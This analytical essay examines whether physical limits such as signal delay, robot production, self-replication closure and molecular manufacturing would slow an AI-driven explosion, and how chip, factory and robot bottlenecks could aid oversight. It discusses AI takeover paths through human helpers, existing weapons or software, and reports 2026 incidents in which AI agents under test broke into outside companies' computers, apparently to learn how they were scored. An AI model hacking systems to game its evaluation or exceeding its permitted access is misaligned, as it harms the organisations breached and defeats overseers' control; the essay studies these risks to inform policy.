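Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. A signal therefore needs about 50 milliseconds to cover 10,000 kilometres, and as long again for the answer to come back. The larger a system is, the less often its most distant parts can consult each other:

| Distance across the system | Time for a question and answer | Exchanges per second |
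|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.1 microseconds | 10 million |
| 1 kilometre | 10 microseconds | 100,000 |
| 10,000 kilometres | 100 milliseconds | 10 |

Real networks are slower, because switches add delays and cables don't run straight.

Takahashi compares this with the human brain, which takes about 100 milliseconds to respond to something because of its size and the speed of its nerves. A system spread over 10,000 kilometres would need about as long to make a decision that drew on all its parts, though each part could do an immense amount of work in the meantime.

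If the hypothetical run used sites 10,000 kilometres apart, and every step had to wait for an exchange between them, the run would take at least 231 days. If each site kept all the layers and the sites compared results only once per batch, the delay would total 28 hours, which a developer could accept in a run of several weeks. The sites would still have to send a lot of data after every batch, so cable capacity might be a bigger problem than the delay.

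A system can avoid much of the waiting by letting distant copies of itself act alone, such as copies that might run separate factories. Takahashi points out that if the connection fails, a copy can either act on information that may be out of date or wait until the copies agree again, so it can't be sure of an answer that is both quick and consistent. Human organisations with branches abroad manage with much longer delays, so this should not stop a system from growing, though it may make the system behave more like many agents than one.

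Whether growth increases signal delay depends on the kind of growth. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an increasingly efficient computer, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers. Only outward growth has to lengthen connections. An AI that got most of its compute by building data centres around the world would become more powerful, but it wouldn't be able to think any faster as a unit.

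The delay also matters more when the parts run faster. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. At that speed, a 100-millisecond delay would be like one to ten seconds for a person. At a million times human speed, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, it would be like more than a day. But a round of improvement that takes months has time for tens of millions of 100-millisecond exchanges, so the delay would significantly slow only a process that needed most of them in sequence. Signal delay could become the main obstacle only after something else had cut the rounds to days or hours.

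## Could robots or self-copying machines do without the human part of the chain?

Even if a round of AI research took only days, people would still have to mine the copper, build the power stations and run the chip factories, and people are the slowest input to increase. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how machines might take over this work and guess how fast physical output could then grow. Forethought labels the paper a "rough research note" and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions.

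### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. AI can learn office work from documents and screen recordings, but data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it has trained it, while even a perfect robot design would take years to turn into millions of robots. They divide the growth into stages:

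| Stage | What does the physical work | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People who follow advice from AI | About tenfold, once |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Doubles about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Doubles in days or weeks |

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch their work and correct it. The tenfold figure comes from multiplying three guesses: a factor of two from better individual work, three from better-run firms, and another two from office workers moving into manual jobs. The first two guesses are based on studies in which the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm.

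These factors probably overlap, since good firms do well partly because they have better workers and equipment. American aircraft plants only tripled their output per worker during the war, even with new buildings and tools. A chip plant that already runs day and night could not make ten times as many chips, however well AI directed its staff. The tenfold gain therefore looks too high for the industries that matter most to a growing AI system.

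Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. The simpler one compares the value of what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake). If they had made only more factories, doubling that capital would have taken about two years. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four, but construction delays would lengthen it, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate about a year or less.

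The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best people would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because making robots in huge numbers would require new factories. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers whose salaries are part of the price.

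Unlike the first method, this one relies on a robot earning $240,000 a year, which it would do only while labour is scarce. Hundreds of millions of robots would compete with one another and drive that figure down, so the payback time is better evidence of how eagerly investors would buy the first robots than of how fast a robot economy could double. The note is also inconsistent. Its main text puts the first doublings at around a year, but an appendix ends with "a few years". Binder's more careful calculation also gave roughly a year.

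Growth should then speed up as robots get cheaper. In many industries, costs fall by a steady proportion each time production doubles. From published figures, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year. The number of robots doubles three times in the first three years, three more in the next year and a half, and three more in the nine months after that. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots, compared with 38 times as many at a steady yearly doubling.

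But those published figures measure cost, and a robot that costs half as much does not necessarily take half as long to build. Construction lags would slow the later doublings most, as they do in Binder's model. Davidson and Hadshar warn that one kind of equipment whose cost fell slowly could hold back all the others.

### How many robots there are now

The second stage would start from a very small number of capable robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate production of five kinds:

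| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled (mostly robot vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids does not establish a reliable trend. Most buyers want them for research or marketing, since current humanoids can do little useful work, and there are still so few that their number is easy to double. Denain and Rivière trust the figure for four-legged robots more, because companies use those for inspection and security.

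They then imagine that robots learn to do most manual work and that demand becomes almost unlimited at the end of 2027. New factories would come first. Tesla's plant in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, so a robot factory in China might take six to nine months. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, though an American car maker could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Those factories would need 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them, far fewer than the car industry already employs.

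Most parts would not hold production back either. The world makes seven billion cameras a year and tens of billions of bearings. The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has between 20 and 40 reducers of several types. In the design that Denain and Rivière use, six are planetary reducers and four are cycloidal. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal ones a year, so either type limits production to about

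3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

and only if nobody else gets any. That is about thirty times the output of 2025, or five doublings.

The limit set by reducer supply should rise quickly. Reducers need only micrometre accuracy, compared with nanometres for advanced chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise reducer output ten- to thirtyfold by 2030. Dexterous robot hands could use up part of the gain, because each hand on Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 motorised joints. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

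Production would have to double about every seven months for five years to reach even the plausible range. That is a little faster than American aircraft production grew during the war. Yet ten million robots working around the clock would do only as much work as about 40 million people, roughly 1 per cent of the world's workforce. A robot workforce could therefore grow extremely fast at first and still leave nearly all the work to people for several years.

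### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people build the robots. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, treat robot-built robots as a separate source of growth and work out when it would feed itself. Their condition is

(r/δ)·e^(Ka) > 1

where *r* is the number of new robots that each existing robot accounts for in a year, δ is the share of robots that wear out in a year, *a* is the number of robots in billions, and *K* measures how much each robot's productivity changes as their number grows. Suppose productivity stays the same, so that *K* is zero, and robots last five years, so that δ is 0.2. Each robot must then account for more than one new robot every five years.

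That target seems easy to meet if you count only the workers who assemble the robots. The American company Agility plans to employ 500 people at a plant that would make up to 10,000 humanoids a year, or 20 per worker. Other people mine the metal, cut the gears and make the processors, and the model leaves these supply chains out. If robots took over assembly alone, output could not grow any faster than the supply of parts from those people.

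The dates in the paper depend heavily on its assumptions. In its main scenario, people organise all the production without help from robots, and the number of humanoids grows from 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050, doubling about every 18 months on average. Robots become as numerous as people by 2050 only under what Zaccone and colleagues call a deliberately extreme assumption about how early robots start building one another.

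### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's factory

Whether machines could make all their own parts is an older question. In the 1940s John von Neumann, whose growth model Binder uses, asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. There seemed to be a logical obstacle. The machine needs a description of itself, but the description is part of the machine, so the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever.

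Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use its description twice. He imagined a machine with a memory tape, floating among spare parts. It reads the tape as instructions, picks out the parts it needs and joins them together. When the new machine is complete, the old one copies the tape into it without interpreting the contents. Biologists later discovered that cells use their DNA in much the same way.

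The weakness of this picture is that somebody has to make the spare parts. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) gives an extreme example, a robot that needs only to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. It copies itself in a sense, but it still depends on the whole production chain. Anyone who claims that a machine can copy itself should therefore say what it starts from.

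During a ten-week summer study in 1980, the NASA team sketched a 100-tonne factory that would land on the Moon and build a complete copy of itself from lunar soil every working year. The factory would spread out into a disc 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells. Robots would mine the soil, and a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials. The team described its figures as crude estimates, and the ranges are wide. The chemical plant, for example, might weigh anywhere from 15 to 76 tonnes.

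After a first working year of setup, nine annual doublings would give 512 factories by the end of the tenth working year. That is twenty calendar years, since NASA assumed that the factory would work half the time. The team also considered a faster plan in which all the existing factories cooperate on the next one, so that a thousand factories would finish a new 100-tonne factory in a thousandth of a year, or under nine hours. This plan would give about 12,000 factories in the same period, but it ignores any minimum time for construction.

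Copying makes the most difference to very large jobs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an earlier NASA calculation for making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-tonne factory would take 6,000 years, or less than twenty if it could copy itself. Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, said in 1979 that engineers could develop such a self-copying machine in a decade or so. Nobody has built one, but NASA never funded the plan, so we can infer little from this about how hard the machine would be to build.

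### The last few per cent

The NASA team's main concern was closure, the share of its parts, energy and instructions that a self-copying system can supply itself. A factory with full closure needs only raw materials and an energy source such as sunlight. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had suggested that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible. The team called the rest "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

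A small missing share soon adds up to a lot. Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 99 per cent of its own mass and imports 1 per cent, so each new copy needs one tonne from outside. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024. That is 1,023 new factories, which need 1,023 tonnes of imports, or more than ten times the mass of the original factory:

| Closure | Imports for 10 doublings | Imports for 20 doublings |
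|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 tonnes | 10.5 million tonnes |
| 96% | 4,092 tonnes | 4.2 million tonnes |
| 99% | 1,023 tonnes | 1.05 million tonnes |
| 100% | None | None |

If the supplier can send only 50 tonnes a year, the system can add at most 50 new factories a year, even when it has a thousand factories that could otherwise build a thousand more. Growth then changes from repeated doubling to a fixed amount each year. High closure therefore postpones the dependence on outside suppliers but doesn't end it, and each further halving of the imported share allows only one more doubling.

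Raw materials are one reason why the last few per cent are so hard. The Moon's soil contains every element the factory needs, but some of them only in traces. The NASA team calculated how much soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass:

| Mix of materials | Elements used | Soil for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average person's use, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
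| American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for more than 90 per cent closure, and nearly all the digging is needed to reach the last 10 per cent.

Machines cause a similar problem. To make a missing part, the factory needs another machine, which has parts that the factory may also be unable to make. As in Leontief's tables, the final total depends on whether each round of additions is smaller than the last. If each added part requires half a further new part on average, the list ends up twice as long as it began. If it requires nine-tenths of one, the list ends up ten times as long, and at one or more it grows without end. The NASA team argued that the list must end, because the world has a limited number of kinds of machine and together they make one another. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient set could be, and nobody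 seems to have found out since.

Electronics are the worst case. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, point out that chips weigh almost nothing but the equipment that makes them is heavy and complicated. A factory that makes its own chips has to copy that equipment too. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) says more generally that a fully closed factory has to be heavier than one with 80 per cent closure because it needs more kinds of manufacturing. The extra mass slows copying. If chip-making equipment added 100 tonnes to NASA's factory and the factory still produced 100 tonnes a year, each copy would take two years instead of one.

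Metzger and colleagues would avoid this by giving up on a single machine that copies itself. They observe that no business copies itself, and that living species depend on many others. In their plan, one laboratory on the Moon would make chips for every other site. The first machines from Earth would build heavier, cruder ones out of poor alloys, and each generation would make more of its own electronics, rising from 90 per cent to 95, 99 and finally 100. In their spreadsheet model, the plan needs between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth. The model leaves out the cost of developing the technology. It also assumes that robots will learn to build lithography machines as easily as people do, though getting robots to do this is the hardest part of the problem.

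The opposite approach is to reduce what the system needs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that closure favours common minerals and simple machines over sophisticated ones. That may suit a factory that makes oxygen or building materials, but it suits an intelligent system less well, because the purpose of its growth is to gain compute. Older kinds of chip are easier to produce, but the system would need more of them, and more electricity, to do the same amount of calculation.

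On Earth, the economy already makes all its own machines, and the only thing it cannot manufacture is its workers. For an economy of robots, the vitamin part is whatever work they still cannot do, like the one task in twenty in Binder's example. Independence would be harder for a single AI system, which would have to control or replace a whole supply chain that now runs through dozens of countries. A much shorter chain would help it more than better robots would.

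### What living things prove

Living things have the shortest production chains known. Some bacteria can grow on sugar, water and a few salts, and some algae need only light, air, water and minerals. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) gives about 500 seconds as the shortest time in which a bacterium can copy itself. So a complete factory that runs on simple inputs and doubles in minutes is possible.

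Bacteria copy themselves quickly largely because they are small. No machine can copy itself faster than it can process its own mass. The first set of lunar equipment in Metzger's plan weighs 7.7 tonnes and prints 4 kilograms of parts an hour, so it needs about 80 days of continuous printing to match its own weight. With the printers on sale in 2016, it would need nine months or more. A bacterium's equivalent of a printer is the ribosome, which makes proteins. A ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids and can link roughly 20 a second, so it can make the protein for another ribosome in about six minutes. According to Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, the slow construction of ribosomes is one limit on how fast cells divide, and simpler ribosomes might let them divide faster.

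Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria are too simple to guide the third stage, so they look at animals with brains. In ideal conditions a population of fruit flies doubles in about a day, and rats double in about six weeks, which is why they estimate days or weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses fruit flies as a guide to how fast industry could grow at its peak. It adds that evolution cannot plan ahead, for example by accepting slow growth for a while to build something that speeds up growth later. A designer could, so the fastest machines might double faster than the fastest animals.

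The comparison is weaker evidence about what such machines could make. Organisms produce wood, bone, silk and shell, all at mild temperatures and mostly in water. Some algae build shells of silica, but no organism refines silicon to the purity that chips need, smelts steel or draws copper wire. People also can't instruct a fruit fly to build something else, such as a motor. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small machines could multiply first and then, on instructions from AI, make larger and more complicated things. Animals do something similar when they grow from a single cell, but they can grow only the bodies they have evolved to grow. Fruit flies also rely on other organisms for their food, so their closure is well below 100 per cent.

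Nutrients, energy and heat also limit how long fast copying can continue. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it and its descendants kept doubling every 500 seconds, they would outweigh the Earth in under 19 hours. In practice, bacteria growing that fast run out of food almost at once. Some bacteria in harsh environments take around a thousand years to double.

The energy needed is large as well. Cells use about 10,000 joules for each gram of growth, by the figures in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*. A kilogram of bacteria that doubled in 500 seconds would need

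10,000,000 joules ÷ 500 seconds = 20,000 watts

or as much as seven or eight electric kettles. Most of this would turn into heat, and without cooling the bacteria would boil within about a minute. Better design might not help very much. MIT News reports a calculation by the physicist Jeremy England that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off at most about six times as much heat as it must to copy itself. That limit applies to copying *E. coli*, however, and a different kind of machine would have a different one.

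The growth of solar-powered machines depends on the area they cover. About 200 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. If a layer of machines used all of it and needed as much energy per gram as bacteria do, it could add about 1.7 kilograms per square metre a day. A layer of 10 kilograms per square metre would then take about six days to double. Plants capture only a few per cent of the light, and present solar panels take around a year to generate the energy used to make them. Solar-powered machines could therefore double in days in principle, but only with much better technology and while there is empty ground to spread over.

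Davidson and Hadshar checked whether the Earth would fill up before robots got that fast. Five per cent of the Earth's sunlight could power 10¹⁴ robots as efficient as the human body, about a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. That leaves room for 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubled after every three, the doubling time would fall from a year to about nine hours. The arithmetic is right, but it relies on extending a trend in cost across a billionfold increase in production and treating it as a trend in speed.

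### Molecular manufacturing

The third stage needs machines that combine the speed of cells with the range of factories. Burkhead and Brown argued about this idea, called molecular manufacturing, in 1999. Its best-known advocate is the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in the 1980s that tiny machines could build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position. His main evidence is that ribosomes already follow digital instructions to assemble complicated molecules. Since ribosomes evolved without foresight, he argues, engineers should be able to design machines that work with stronger materials.

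The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize, thought this was impossible. He argued that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and that the mechanical fingers needed to do this would not fit because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied in a published exchange in 2003 that his machines would have no such fingers and would guide whole molecules into place, as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or silicon crystals.

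Smalley and Drexler were each persuasive on part of the question. Smalley's argument about fingers did not fairly describe what Drexler had proposed, and cells show that molecular machines can build copies of themselves. But cells are evidence only for the kind of chemistry they use. Drexler wanted machines that work without water on much harder materials, and no organism or laboratory experiment has shown that a whole system of them could function. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet predict reliably how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be.

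If molecular manufacturing works, hardware would no longer need a long production chain, and an intelligent system might skip the robot factories, as Cotra suggests. The system would still have to develop the first machines by experiment, because nobody has tested most of the chemistry. It would also need microscopes and other instruments from the existing chain. A few well-equipped laboratories might be enough, so the work would depend much more on how many experiments the system needed than on how fast mines and steel mills can grow.

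## Does slow physical growth make an intelligent system less dangerous?

Until robots or molecular machines can replace the whole production chain, an intelligent system will need people to mine its copper, run its power stations and repair its servers. Some people infer that it would not threaten the lives or freedom of much of humanity in the meantime. This assumes that a system could do great harm only by growing, or that people would make good use of the extra time.

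### Dependence and visibility

Timothy B. Lee defends the inference from slow physical growth to less danger in a discussion of one of his essays on his newsletter, Understanding AI. He considers whether AI systems might build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation, and supposes that an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. He argues that it would need large factories to build killer robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world, these factories would require permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory workers would guess what they were making, and some would report it. If the system chose an empty Pacific island instead, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could make small arms, but a global war also requires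 heavy equipment. Lee concludes that somebody would notice and stop any such project long before it became a global threat.

He also doubts that a system could overcome these obstacles by persuading people to help. Discussing another essay on Understanding AI, he argues that people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, while an AI starts with no friends. He adds that if a stranger kept asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would soon tell them not to answer. A reader replied by asking whether large organisations have been any good at resisting fraudulent emails. Lee's point has also weakened over time, since many people now talk to AI systems every day and some trust them a good deal.

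Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a more general reason for doubt. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because his society has saved up other people's discoveries. An AI twice as clever as any person would therefore get a larger share of the same technology, but not technology twice as good. Even with von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years.

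If an AI system's power depends on its place in society, people can decide how much power to give it. Grace points out that AI systems may have no property, vote or pay, that their earnings may go to their owners, and that employers may avoid systems whose aims they can't check. If AI did only a small share of the world's thinking for a long time, people would also learn to deal with its attempts to gain power before it did most of the thinking.

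This argument is strongest when applied to a few systems slightly cleverer than people. Millions of copies working together would be more like a society than a single genius, and Grace accepts that such a group could achieve far more. She also thinks AI would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and she ends by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern". The restrictions she describes would protect people only as long as people kept imposing them, even when giving the systems more freedom was more profitable.

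### Harm without growth

How much physical growth a catastrophe requires depends on the catastrophe:

| Outcome | Physical growth needed |
|---|---|
| Mass death from existing weapons or a new disease | Little or none |
| Lasting control of governments, with human helpers | Little at first |
| Human extinction that the system itself survives | A self-sufficient production chain |
| Machines taking the land and energy that people live on | Industry many times its present size |

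Slow growth clearly postpones the last two. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the last one on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Using up those resources would take many doublings of industry, but people would suffer well before then.

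Cotra says in her conversation with Lee that AI systems seem to need self-sufficiency to carry out a full extinction. That is true of systems that need to keep running afterwards. A system that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive, but it may still be able to kill them. That reason doesn't protect them if the system miscalculates, has a goal it can finish before the power fails, or is carrying out the orders of a person who wants mass death.

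The workers may also be a small part of humanity, so a system that needed them could still allow most people to die. If Cotra's guess of tens of millions is right, the present AI population depends on less than 1 per cent of the people alive. Those people depend in turn on farmers, doctors and others, so the true number may be much higher.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, includes bioweapons among the dangers of rapid technological progress. A pathogen copies itself in the people it infects, so its maker does not need a large industry. Limits on steel and chip production are therefore poor evidence about how fast such a weapon could appear. Someone would still have to do laboratory work, which may be slow and which others may notice.

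Governments already have thousands of nuclear weapons, so an AI would not need to build any. Lee would not give AI control of weapons or other key infrastructure, and he agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His case for safety therefore depends on this policy as well as on slow growth. One of his readers objects that armed forces everywhere are already working on autonomous weapons. Another objects that this precaution would give up much of what robots could produce. This second reader would prefer to give AI systems the same goals as people, though he admits that nobody may manage it.

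### Using what already exists

The robot army in Lee's example starts from nothing and belongs to a secretive buyer. A system could get further by using people and equipment already in place. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a powerful AI that has no body apart from the computers it runs on but can give people directions, order materials and direct experiments. One of Lee's readers similarly points out that he can earn money from a remote job and use it to hire people in cities he will never visit.

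Other readers suggest a system could take over software that people already obey, such as the programs that tell warehouse staff what to pack or drivers where to turn. Lee replies that he can't see how to get from traffic jams and toy drones to taking over the world. He accepts that AI may disrupt politics in unpredictable ways, but says this is a very different claim from human extinction. He is right about that, and the examples fall far short of conquest. But a system that could influence governments might get them to build things it could never build in secret.

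People in the production chain could refuse to help a dangerous system only if they knew they were supplying it. Most of them, like Read's loggers, don't know where their work ends up, so a boycott would be very hard to organise. A copper miner, for example, cannot withhold copper from the system if the metal passes through six other firms first. The few companies that make advanced chips could refuse more easily because they know who their large customers are.

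Even when people know exactly what they are building, they may be glad to build it. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* summarises an interview in which Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, imagines superintelligent systems putting their resources into robotics and converting car factories into robot factories, which gives them a robot economy within months. That is probably too fast, since converted car plants would still run short of the precision gears that limit robot production. But the companies and governments in this scenario want the robots, so they have no reason to hide the factories. Lee's permits and suspicious workers offer protection only if people see a new factory as a sign that something is wrong, and today's largest data centres are being built in full view.

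Cotra and Lee also discuss a society in which AI makes the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace the people, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra is more concerned about how many people the system would need, arguing that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people acting under threat or by choice could make a takeover possible. Lee expects the number to stay much higher because the remaining tasks are so scattered. For example, a mine in Chile might still need someone on site for the last 1 per cent of the work.

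His argument is a good reason to expect dependence to last, but only until machines can do the last 1 per cent too. By then, people might have handed over so much of the economy and the armed forces that they could not safely take it back.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says recent incidents resemble the rogue-agent behaviour that some people fear.

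The break-ins weaken the argument from visibility, at least for computer systems. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A week's delay in noticing a robot factory would hardly matter, because the factory takes months to build, but here a week was more than twice as long as the whole attack.

These incidents are not evidence that physical growth can be fast. A break-in may give a system access to more compute, but it doesn't increase the number of chips in the world. The agents ran on computers that people had built and supplied with power, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what they had done.

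According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A system could improve at all of these without a new mine or chip factory.

### How much time slow growth gives

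Suppose that a system's stock of robots, or of anything else that makes it dangerous, doubles in a time *T*. The time people have to respond is then

time to respond = T × log₂(size at which it is too late ÷ size at which people notice)

| Doubling time | If people notice at a fiftieth of the dangerous size | If they notice at a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 17 years | 7 years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 2.3 years |
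| 2 months | 11 months | 4.6 months |

Detecting the system's growth early gives a government as much extra time as greatly slowing that growth would. If the system doubles in size every year, a government that waits for clear evidence could lose more than half of its time to respond. The formula also assumes that the system has to build what it uses. A system that gained control of an existing army could reach the dangerous size in a single step.

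MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that institutions would have too little time even if physical limits slowed progress considerably. After allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they still think AI would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress within a decade. To illustrate, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replays the last century at ten times its real speed. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

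People and institutions would not speed up to match faster technology. After Pfizer reported its vaccine trial results, American regulators took almost a month to hold a meeting to consider them, possibly because their rules require at least 15 days' public notice. If technology advanced ten times as fast as now, a month's delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does today. AI advisers might help officials decide faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and fixed schedules to remain a bottleneck.

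Their comparison is less convincing for weapons that need a lot of industry. The Manhattan Project had to build enormous plants to make its uranium and plutonium, and such a long production chain would stop anyone from finishing a project like that in three months. If research sped up and construction did not, governments would see many new designs before anyone could produce them in quantity. They would have more time than the replay suggests, but also more designs to worry about at once.

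Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the danger comes from building such a system at all. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports their book's claim that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that researchers will probably overcome whatever obstacles remain. For example, programs once struggled to tell a cat from a car, but later learned to play Go and hold a conversation. These were all research problems, so this progress is weak evidence about how quickly anyone can complete physical projects, such as opening a copper mine.

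People could still lose control of an intelligent system that grows slowly. If they build it with the wrong goals and never correct them, slow growth only delays the disaster. The extra years make people safer if they use them to find out what the system's goals are while they can still change it or switch it off.

### Bottlenecks as points of oversight

Governments could use some physical bottlenecks to see who is building very large AI systems, and perhaps to limit them. The best places to do this have few suppliers and are hard to hide or replace:

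| Bottleneck | Why it is useful for oversight | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One company makes them, and each takes a large team months to install | Use the hundreds already in factories |
| Advanced processors and memory | A few companies make them | Use chips already sold, which are small and easy to move |
| Very large data centres | Their buildings and power lines are easy to see | Divide the work among smaller sites |
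| Turbines and transformers | Waiting lists show who has ordered them | Buy small or second-hand equipment |

EUV machines are the easiest to control, but controlling them takes the longest to have an effect. If ASML stopped selling them tomorrow, existing factories would go on making chips, and better software would get more out of the chips already in use. Inspections at data centres could have an effect much sooner, because inspectors could check what the existing chips were doing. But there are many more data centres than lithography companies, and a powerful system might be able to hide its activity from the inspectors.

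Robots may offer another place for oversight. One of Lee's readers on Understanding AI suggests banning robots that are as dexterous as people, so that computers keep needing human repair crews. Another would allow repair robots if an on-site operator controls them and they take no orders over the internet. The first reader answers that inspectors can spot capable hands on a robot much more easily than a hidden wireless connection. This seems right, and it applies to chips as well, since inspectors can count processors but can't tell by looking at them what software they are running.

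A bottleneck also gives power to whoever controls it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, so that no single group can take control of advanced AI. But if a second company in another country made EUV machines, buyers refused by the first could go to the second. Governments may have to choose between keeping the supply chain easy to police and preventing anyone from seizing it.

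A bottleneck that slows one developer may leave its rivals free to continue. Since 2019 the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, which holds back Chinese chipmakers but not TSMC, Samsung or Intel. If one company holds back while chips are scarce, it may even help the others. Suppose three developers each buy a third of the supply. If one stops buying, the other two can each buy half, which is 50 per cent more than before, and the world's total compute grows just as fast.

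Countries also differ in what slows them down. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if most governments resisted rapid industrial growth, "it only takes a few countries to break ranks". They worry that authoritarian states might grow faster than democracies because they can make their people save more and can ignore environmental rules. A country that scrapped its building permits would avoid a delay that other countries chose to keep. But it would still need lithography machines from ASML, so a limit on those could slow every country at once until someone else learned to make them.
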